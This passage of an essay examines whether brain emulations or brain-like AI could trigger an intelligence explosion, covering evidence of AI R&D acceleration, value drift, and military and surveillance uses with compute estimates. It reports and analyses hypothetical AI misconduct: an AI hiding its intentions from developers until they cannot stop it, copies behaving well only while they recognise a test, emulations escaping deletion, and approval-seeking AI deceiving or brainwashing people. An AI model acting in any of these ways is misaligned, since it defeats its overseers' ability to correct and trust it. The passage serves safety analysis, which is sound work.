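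A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument. If people could train a "superteacher" better at teaching teachers than anyone alive, there should be a teaching explosion. We don't expect one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't make pupils 10% better at teaching. Chalmers thinks designing machines may be different, since pupils' brains limit what teaching can do. An emulated brain would start with the same limits, so the parody fits this case better than it fits AI in general.

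Some ways of improving a brain model would also give steady gains at best. For example, its owners could edit copies at random and keep the best one, but a more intelligent copy wouldn't make the next random edits any more likely to help. The gains could grow only if the improved copies learned to choose better edits.

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. But AI could supply that effort itself, because better AI amounts to a larger and more able research staff. They therefore add up two effects on the rate of discovery, one from existing knowledge and one from more capable AI:

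(effect of knowledge on discovery) + (effect of AI ability on discovery × effect of knowledge on AI ability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the total exceeds 1, progress speeds up without more human researchers or computing power. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless something else increases. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

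The total can also change over time. Suppose a system depends on two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no resources at all, the system would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that stalls when only the part AI can't improve is left. A brain model could easily go through one. Emulated programmers might quickly make the simulation software more efficient, then find that further gains depended on working out what a particular circuit in the cortex does.

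### Critics of the explosion

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries on his paper wholeheartedly endorsed an intelligence explosion and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it. He was disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the argument may depend largely on it.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz reasoned indirectly from Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they probably already have, and they would run so many simulated worlds that we are probably in one. Prinz suggested that our creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would have little reason to fear us, because they would probably run millions of simulations at once and leave nearly all of them unobserved, with safeguards to keep anything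 from getting out.

This exchange rests on guesses about beings nobody has observed, so it gives little reason to change our estimate either way. Prinz also argued, more simply, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might end civilisation first. Chalmers accepts this, because his conclusion applies only if nothing stops the process.

Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), argued that intelligence depends on having a body and is more than information processing. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn made a similar point about culture. On this view, a brain model alone in a data centre would lack much of what makes people able to learn and invent. Chalmers replied that engineers could give the model a robot body and the company of other intelligent machines, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain.

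Chalmers's reply shows that lacking a body or company need not prevent the model from improving, but providing them may slow it down. A model with a robot body learns at the speed of the physical world. A virtual world can run faster, but the model can't use it to discover facts about nature that the virtual world's programmers didn't know. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would make an intelligence explosion level off. Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and that the model could have one.

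Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is likely but questions whether anyone would notice it. If everything in a virtual world sped up equally, its inhabitants would see no change, because their clocks would speed up too. Outsiders might see them become too fast to follow, without being able to tell whether they had become more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that insiders would probably notice, because some processes would not speed up, and that even an explosion inside a virtual world would affect the world outside. He agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

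Hutter also argued that speed and intelligence are hard to distinguish, and Chalmers accepts this. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. We would probably call it far more intelligent than us, even if each step of its thinking was ordinary. But to fit five years into a second, it would have to run about 160 million times faster than a person, and networks would struggle to support even a thousandfold speed-up of an emulation.

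Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that someone able to build the next machine chooses not to. The machines themselves might decline if they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. An emulated person, for example, may not want to design their own replacement.

### Growth across an economy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes growth that comes from copying minds rather than from a single machine redesigning itself. Employers copy emulated workers, the workers produce more, and the income pays for more computers to run more copies. The whole economy of emulations can grow this way even if the minds themselves hardly improve.

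Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in their model. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any contribution from AI research. They expect it to be slower than the research loop, and in Hanson's economy someone would still have to build the chip factories and power stations. But it is less fragile in one respect, because it doesn't require each mind to be better at designing minds than the last.

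In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson argued that other kinds of growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add only 90 points, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today but would fall far short of AI++. He also saw no evidence that culture could close the gap in that time.

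### Evidence from AI that is not built from a brain

The only available test of this kind of feedback comes from current AI, which is not built from a model of the brain. AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and may never do so.

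More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a stricter threshold. It requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later document gave a figure of about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

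A newer outside estimate is higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that overall progress is about twice as fast as before, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

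METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

Outsiders can't fully check the 80% figure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, but accepted that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

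Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Even if she is right, a doubled rate doesn't prove that each improvement is speeding up the next. Anthropic's scores rose at one steady rate until about October 2025, then at a steady rate roughly twice as fast. A single increase like this could be a one-off benefit from a useful tool. An intelligence explosion would require the rate to keep rising even if the company stopped adding staff and computing power. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

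### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this in September 2026 with a rough calculation. They rearranged their condition into a product of three quantities:

(return on research effort) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to better algorithms) > 1

One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to measure AI ability. The return on research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. The response of ability to better algorithms is about 6.5. For each improvement to make the next one easier, each extra point on the index must therefore raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

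To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold boost. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The researchers concluded that the feedback is strengthening but not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

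This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. With that estimate, the return on research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the condition would already be met. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher.

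METR's newer data are also inconclusive. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. That doubling would meet the 15% standard only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Individual productivity overstates the effect on research overall, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

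Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also judge that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return on research in three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months if AI took over all of the research and nothing else held progress back.

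It is very uncertain whether each improvement would make the next one easier. Training a new model can take three months or more, experiments need scarce computing power, and some tasks may resist automation. Some of the paper's co-authors also work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they know AI development first-hand, but their employers are trying to automate it.

These results probably overstate how quickly an emulation could improve. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so a model can quickly test a change to its training software. A change to an emulated brain may take months of simulated life to judge, and if the higher estimates of the computing required are right, the emulation would run slower than a living brain. Current AI is a better guide to brain-like AI than to emulations, because developers could train and retrain brain-like AI in much the same way.

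## Would an improved brain model keep human values?

Anyone who builds a strong AI from scratch has to give it a goal, and a very capable system can satisfy most simple goals in ways nobody wanted. In his essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an AI that might drug a person by force to maximise the probability that they are happy. A faithful emulation seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to specify its values. It starts with the original person's values, including many they could never put into words. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers, describes emulation as a possible route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

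This argument is reasonable for an unedited copy that runs at normal speed and has other people for company. 80,000 Hours points out that an emulation may also be easier to understand than other AI, because people have long experience of judging one another. But a copy that left out the chemistry behind the person's moods might lack some of their values from the start. Editing, selection or experience could later cause value drift, an unintended change in what a mind wants, even in a perfect copy.

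### How each step could change what the copy wants

Editing the model is the most direct threat to its values, because the same brain chemicals often affect both abilities and values. Dopamine, for example, influences how people learn and what they want, so an edit meant to speed up learning could change what the copy pursues. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most experiments of this kind to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Its owners would notice such damage, but could easily miss a slight loss of patience or honesty.

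Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, so it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times human intelligence. If each generation has a 2% chance of losing something important without anyone noticing, the chance that this never happens is 0.98^49, or about 37%. At a 5% risk per generation, it falls to about 8%. Nobody knows the real risk per generation, but it would have to be very low for a long series to be safe.

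Selection can also push values steadily in one direction. If test scores had a correlation of 0.3 with indifference to other people, the best of 100 copies, which leads by 2.5 standard deviations, would on average be 0.75 standard deviations more indifferent than the rest (0.3 × 2.5), even though nobody had selected for indifference. If every round moved a copy's values one step in the same direction, they would be 49 steps from their starting point after 49 rounds. They would be only about seven steps away (√49) if each step went forwards or backwards at random, because the steps would partly cancel.

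Owners could test character as well as ability. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. Because a restarted copy forgets earlier tests, an examiner could offer it the same bribe a hundred times in slightly different ways. These tests would become less reliable as copies grew more intelligent than their examiners, because a copy that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

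Experience changes values too, and a fast emulation would accumulate it quickly. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 19 years between weekly checks by its owners. If it spent those years alone, it might become very strange. Its owners could reduce the isolation by running a small group together at a lower speed. But the emulations would still live in a world unlike any that human motives developed in, and 80,000 Hours argues that those motives might not last there.

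An improved emulation might also gain more power than any human has held. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes debates with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist, whether decency would survive such power. The pessimist argues that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, and that a mind far cleverer than everyone else could lie without that risk. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, even when nobody is watching, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

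Lee is weak evidence of how an emulation would behave, because he needed other people to carry out his decisions, and an emulation that could staff a government with its own copies would not need them. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the mind has the right kind of pride in its own conduct.

### If only some human values survived

An improved emulation might lose only some of its human values. It might then create a world that was unjust or dull by our standards but still had people in it. By contrast, an AI whose sole goal was to make solar cells would see people only as obstacles or raw material, and would probably wipe them out if it became powerful enough. This is some reason to expect that attempts to improve an emulation would more often end somewhere between the best outcome and extinction.

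However, human values depend on one another, so losing one can do more damage than expected. Byrnes proposes that two inherited rewards explain much of human kindness. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when someone they like feels good. Approval Reward makes them feel good when someone they like thinks well of them, and over time it develops into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a habit of following social norms. A powerful mind that kept its sympathy, one of the best human motives, but lost its respect for people's wishes might cause a catastrophe by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin to maximise pleasure.

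Some outcomes could even be worse than extinction, because people sometimes enjoy the suffering of others. Byrnes's account also includes Schadenfreude Reward, which is pleasure at an enemy's pain, and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights with enemies. A faithful emulation would inherit both. If editing weakened its sympathy but left its desire for revenge, it might keep people alive to punish them. This would require a particular kind of damage, and nobody can say how likely it is. An AI with no human motives, such as a solar-cell maker, would have less reason to punish people.

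Owners might limit the damage by going slowly. A copy that was slightly more able than the original, and whose values had drifted only slightly, might work out how to make the next edit more safely. The owners could also stop after a few rounds of edits. Both plans would require every other group with the technology to show the same restraint, and the edited copy to still care about preserving its old values. It might not care, just as a person who has lost their compassion may not want it back.

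It's also hard to say which changes count as drift, because people often change their values for good reasons. Byrnes describes this as a dilemma. If designers fix certain values permanently, they rule out moral progress and may create a mind that copes badly with new situations, but if they fix none, they can't predict what the mind will eventually want.

### Ability without human motives

Brain-like AI needs a separate answer because it doesn't copy any individual and so doesn't inherit anyone's values. Byrnes has written a long series on what values it would have instead, and he describes the latest revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). In the series, he divides the brain into two systems.

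The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Byrnes argues that it learns from scratch. Its connections start with more or less random strengths, so its early outputs are useless, and experience gradually makes them useful.

The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two small and evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. Genes specify what it does. It runs some reflexes by itself, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape growing overhead, and it sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In simplified form, the two systems produce a goal as follows:

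1. The Learning Subsystem tries an action or considers a plan.
2. The Steering Subsystem responds with a reward or a penalty, according to drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for company.
3. The Learning Subsystem adjusts itself so that rewarding thoughts and actions become more likely.
4. Over years, it learns which distant goals lead to reward, and the person comes to want things such as a degree or freedom from debt, which the Steering Subsystem can't understand.

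On this account, a squirrel and a person can have broadly similar learning systems but want very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's brainstem rewards social success.

A developer who wants a capable machine has good reason to copy the brain's learning system, but that system can't learn to pursue anything without a reward. Byrnes notes that a learning program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever. Developers must therefore supply a reward function, the code that scores what the AI does, and they can choose any function they like. They would probably need to include something like curiosity for the AI to learn well, but they wouldn't need compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. As evidence, Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can do science, make elaborate plans and explain what honour requires without feeling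 moved by it.

A company might instead reward the AI for increasing a bank balance. This would work well at first, but a more capable AI could find that hacking the bank earned more. Developers usually respond to such behaviour by turning the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that this method will eventually fail, because an AI that plans well enough will see the developers' intervention as an obstacle and hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it.

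Byrnes thinks that giving the AI a loving upbringing would not be enough. A brain-like AI would keep learning after its developers released it and could lose its early training, much as children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them. Its desires would depend much more on its reward function and the real world than on its "childhood".

Byrnes's division also suggests that an emulation most needs to be accurate in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If human motives begin there, a modeller who copied the cortex carefully and simplified the rest could produce a mind with the original's knowledge and skills but different desires. Tests of memory and reasoning might not detect the difference.

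### How strong is the case for this division?

Byrnes lists researchers who would probably reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. They include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought. Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining, meaning that the cortex is already partly trained at birth. If these critics are right, copying only the cortex's learning rules would leave out some human abilities as well as human motives, and copying the inborn structure too might bring in some of those motives.

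Byrnes also has supporters, among whom he counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolved cost functions train different parts of the cortex praises Byrnes's synthesis. Jeff Hawkins, who has written books on the brain and AI, divides the brain in a similar way but argues that an artificial cortex would be harmless because it would have no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself, since it would do nothing useful without something to steer it.

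The safety argument doesn't depend on the whole theory being true. Even if evolution gave the cortex a head start, a developer could copy what makes people capable and leave out what makes them kind, provided the two are at least partly separable. Sociopaths are reasonable evidence that they are, but this evidence is imperfect because sociopaths have some social drives and grow up in societies that other people maintain.

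Current chatbots are usually polite and follow instructions sensibly, but Byrnes does not think this undermines his warning. He argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, so they also pick up human habits of behaviour. A brain-like AI would learn by seeking reward, which would not give it those habits. One commenter on the essay objected that developers now train language models with more and more reward-based learning, and that a system which starts from imitation might keep human-like goals as it improves. Byrnes was still defending his view of language models in July 2026. Whoever is right, the good behaviour of language models is weak evidence of how an AI that doesn't imitate people would behave.

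### Could designers copy the motives too?

If kindness comes from inherited drives, developers might learn how those drives work and write something similar into the reward function. People may underestimate the need for this because they commonly feel that kindness is natural and that treating people like machinery is a strange exception. Byrnes connects this intuition with Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

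Human social drives are hard to copy because nobody has established how they work. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) by Byrnes describes the main difficulty as a symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone learns that a friend admires them. That knowledge is a pattern of activity in the learned part of the brain. The pattern differs from person to person, so genes can't specify which neurons will hold it. Yet the Steering Subsystem somehow recognises the event and rewards it. Byrnes has sketched a circuit that might do this, but it is still a hypothesis.

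A designer would have one advantage over someone who emulates a whole person, which is the freedom to choose. In his July 2026 notes, Byrnes proposes keeping versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leaving out the rewards for cruelty and for picking fights. He then describes several ways the plan could fail:

- The AI might care about the wrong things. If its test for what deserves sympathy were too narrow, it would ignore some people, and if the test were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
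- It might want people to approve of it and find that deceiving or brainwashing them was the easiest way to achieve this.
- Its wish to increase pleasure might slowly win over its respect for social norms, as it gradually changed the norms themselves.

To reduce the danger of deception, Byrnes looks for ways to make the AI proud of being honest. An AI that learned honesty from people it admired might only learn to seem honest, because seeming honest is what earns their approval. He prefers to start with an AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. He explains his own strict honesty this way, but he isn't sure of the mechanism and calls the plan convoluted. He also thinks the scenario he is planning for, in which many groups can soon build powerful brain-like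 AI, would probably end in human extinction.

### Groups of copies willing to be deleted

Values can also change across a whole population of emulations, even if no individual's values drift. Shulman argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He identifies several pressures in that direction:

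- **Productivity.** Shulman thinks that using a fresh, rested copy for each short task could multiply output severalfold on work that takes less than about an hour. A copy that wanted to survive would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.
- **Experiments.** Selecting the best of many edited or retrained copies is easier if the others accept deletion. If the successful methods work only for that particular mind, rivals can't copy them.
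- **Trust.** Members can agree to deletion after a fixed time, before experience changes their values, so each can rely on the others without contracts or courts.
- **Profit.** An improved emulation is valuable only while it is scarce. A group with shared aims can limit its own numbers without needing the law to stop unlicensed copying.

Groups willing to accept deletion could become the majority with only a modest advantage, if it lasted. Suppose they begin as 1% of all emulations and their numbers grow by 10% a month relative to everyone else's. They would make up about half the population after four years and 99% after eight. If wages fell to the cost of running a copy, as Hanson predicted, emulations with lower output couldn't afford to keep running.

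Shulman points to existing views that might lead someone to agree to deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to some future person, and a copy made last night has plenty of that. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about copies that exist at the same time. People who reject Parfit's view might still give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do.

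A country that forbade such groups might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, which would quickly turn a small lead into military dominance. A government of superorganisms might also accept enormous losses in war, because it could replace the dead. He concludes that only some form of global control could reliably stop the trend.

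The same features could be used to override human values or to protect them. A ruler could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one loyal mind and restart them regularly so that their loyalty never faded. With enough computers, the ruler could have one such official for every resident. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, and Shulman's argument gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

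Restarted copies could also help rival states keep agreements that neither would otherwise trust. In Shulman's proposal for inspecting compliance with a treaty:

1. Each side contributes copies of a mind it trusts to a joint team of inspectors.
2. The team runs inside open-source software that protects its members from tampering and lets all of them see the same evidence.
3. Any member can independently warn the world of a violation, but only in short public messages that leave no room for hidden codes.
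4. After an inspection, the team returns to its saved state and forgets any secrets it saw.

The fourth step is impossible with a human inspector, and it removes a common reason for keeping inspectors out. The scheme still depends on both sides trusting the computers it runs on. If it worked, many superorganisms could combine into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to solve global coordination problems. That authority could prevent competition in which each group has to adopt risky edits because its rivals have.

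Restarting a copy prevents value drift, but it also erases what the copy has learned. To make it more capable, the group would have to edit or retrain the saved version, and each new version would bring back the risk of drift. An undetected flaw in a saved version would also appear in every copy made from it.

### Whose brain, and who controls the copies?

All these dangers concern the loss of human values, but keeping them could be dangerous too. People can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours notes, and a perfect emulation of a tyrant would have the same flaws. It would not age or die. Death has ended the rule of many dictators whom nobody could remove, but an emulated dictator could keep power, and the same opinions, for centuries.

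The first people to be emulated are unlikely to be typical. If scanning destroys the brain, living volunteers will have to be willing to take an extreme risk. Those who agree to experiments on their own copies will also have to tolerate creating and deleting many damaged versions of themselves, which may exclude the most cautious and compassionate candidates. Robin Hanson predicted at the Foresight Institute workshop that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people, and Shulman expects employers to consider a candidate's values and willingness to accept deletion as well as their productivity. None of these criteria selects for kindness, and after enough copying, the characters of a few hundred people could shape most of the world's work.

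Choosing a good person to emulate would not be enough if someone else controlled the computers. An owner could give the emulation false information about the world, or restart it and rephrase a request until it agreed. If it still refused, the owner could edit it or copy someone more obedient. An emulation that controlled its own computers would be free of this pressure, but nobody could correct it if its values changed.

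Limiting the technology to one organisation would make it easier to improve emulations slowly and test them carefully, but it would also give that organisation enormous power. If many groups had the technology, each owner's character would matter less, but competition would encourage hasty edits and favour the superorganisms that Shulman describes. He recommends shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that whatever develops from them starts with benevolent values. Someone would still have to decide which values count as benevolent, and the owners of the first emulations would probably be best placed to do so.

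## How could such a system be used for automated weapons and surveillance?

The owners of the first brain models could put copies to work in an army or a secret police force. Nobody has built such a model, so any account of how it would fight or spy is conjecture. But some of the claims can be checked against history, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many computers the work would take.

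### One operator, many weapons

An army that wants a thousand skilled drone pilots has to train a thousand people, and some will be much better than others. With a brain model, it could train one excellent pilot and copy the trained model. It could also give every unit, however small, a copy of the best planner.

The copies should also be easy to lead. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained why in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation, however much he spends. Copies of one person share a goal and need less management, so an emulation with a thousand times the resources might get a thousand times as much done.

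The speed of a copy would put pressure on human commanders. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, which would strain today's computer networks, an officer who took 30 seconds to approve a target would keep it waiting for what felt like eight hours. If speed decided the battle, a side that insisted on human approval could lose to one that didn't. Keeping a person formally in charge might also add little safety because, as Eckersley pointed out, a drone operator can simply accept every target the software proposes.

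If both sides handed their decisions to such systems, neither could predict how the two systems would react to each other. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for military planners, called this the greatest risk of military AI, because a conflict could start or escalate by accident. He was writing about machine learning, but very fast emulations would have the same problem. He had also told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations that feared one another might want to strike first. An hour's phone call would feel like six weeks to the emulations, so human diplomats would struggle to calm such a crisis.

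A copy of an emulated brain would have less to lose in battle than a human soldier. If an enemy bombed the computers running it, the army could restart a saved version elsewhere and lose only what the copy had learned since the save. A faithful emulation would still inherit the human fear of death, and it might not regard the saved version as itself. Groups of copies that accept deletion would be less troubled by the risk of being destroyed. Their government might also be less cautious about fighting, because it would not have to explain soldiers' deaths to their families.

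The main difficulty is that an emulation would not fit inside a weapon. At the estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking model, one emulation would need a thousand chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 700 watts per chip, they would use 700 kilowatts. The emulation would have to stay in a data centre and control its drone by radio, which an enemy can jam. Distance would also make its speed less useful. A signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach a drone 1,500 km away and return, which would feel like ten seconds to a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's.

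Narrow systems suit most weapons better than brain models would. A missile that has to recognise a tank needs only a small chip and an image classifier. Landmines, which Eckersley counted as robotic weapons, need no intelligence at all. Brain models would be more useful for planning campaigns, designing weapons and breaking into enemy computers.

A human-like mind might still be better at judging what a weapon should attack. Eckersley describes a turtle with markings that make computer vision systems mistake it for a rifle. People see a turtle, and a faithful emulation should too. But people also make fatal mistakes. When an American airstrike killed two Reuters journalists on 12 July 2007, the helicopter's gunners were looking at blurry, long-distance video in which camera equipment looked somewhat like weapons. An emulation of a gunner could easily make the same mistake with the same video,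 and so could every other copy of it.

Shared software creates a similar weakness. Eckersley warned that an attacker who can seize one drone with automated targeting may be able to seize all of them. An army of copies would be even more exposed, because the copies would share a mind as well as software. The data centres would also be obvious targets. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could destroy the whole population of emulations if they lived in a few giant cities, as Robin Hanson imagines.

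### How many watchers would it take?

A secret police force can tap more telephones than its staff can listen to. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. If they had all spent eight hours a day watching the population, they would have had less than three minutes a day for each person. Many had other work, such as guarding buildings or spying abroad, and the Stasi relied on more than 100,000 unofficial informants to make up for the shortage of staff.

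Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Copies of the AI could provide cheap labour that would let a leader use those powers fully, for example by expanding surveillance or enforcing minor laws only against opponents. A copied investigator could also do what a keyword search can't, such as recognise a joke or notice that two friends had given different accounts of the same evening.

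Suppose the ruler of a country of 100 million people wanted as many watchers per person as the Stasi had, and used spiking emulations:

- **Watchers:** 100,000,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 555,000
- **Computing power:** 555,000 × 10^18 = 5.55 × 10^23 FLOP/s
- **Chips:** 5.55 × 10^23 ÷ 10^15 = 555 million

At $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $11 trillion. If each used a kilowatt, including cooling, they would need more electricity than the United States uses on average. Employing 555,000 human watchers at $50,000 each would cost about $28 billion a year, so the ruler could pay them for 400 years for the price of the chips.

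A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, but the owners could keep an emulation working all the time by restarting it from a rested version. Each emulation would then replace about four people, which cuts the total to about 132 million chips. But these figures include only the chips needed for arithmetic, not memory. One emulation needs between 800 and 8,000 terabytes of memory, and a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes each hold only 80 terabytes. Even the smaller, round-the-clock force would therefore need between 1.3 billion and 13 billion chips.

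An army of emulated watchers is therefore far out of reach with current computers. The result is very different for brain-like AI, if Eric Drexler's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s or less is a good guide:

| Type of watcher | FLOP/s for each | Chips for 555,000 watchers | Clusters of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, electrical model with branches | 10^22 | 5.6 trillion | 28 million |
| Emulation, spiking model | 10^18 | 555 million | 2,800 |
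| Brain-like AI | 10^15 | 555,000 | 3 |

If the brain-like watchers worked day and night, a single large cluster would be enough. Forethought makes a similar assumption about efficiency when it estimates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030. But nobody knows how to build a brain-like AI this efficient, and Drexler's comparison of the brain's capacity with that of existing machines does not provide a design.

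Ordinary AI needs even less computing for much of the work. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it reads. A fairly small model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^10 operations per token. If each of the 100 million people spoke and wrote about 15,000 words a day, or 20,000 tokens, reading everything would take:

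100,000,000 × 20,000 × 2 × 10^10 = 4 × 10^22 operations a day

Spread over 24 hours, that is about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. About 4,600 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed could do it, which is fewer than a single emulation needs for its memory. To collect the words, the ruler would also need a microphone near everyone and would have to break into people's phones to read encrypted messages.

A small model would also make many mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 people in the country are organising opposition, and the model flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 9,900 organisers and a million other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. Spending an hour investigating each flagged person to identify the organisers would take humans about 560 working years, while 10,000 brain-like AIs, needing perhaps 10,000 chips, could finish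 in just over four days.

An efficient surveillance state would therefore probably use cheap AI to read everything and more capable AI to judge the difficult cases. Emulations would be a very expensive way to do either job. A ruler who didn't mind arresting innocent people could do without the more capable AI, so mass surveillance is possible before strong AI of any kind exists.

### When nobody can refuse an order

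Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. According to Forethought, people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

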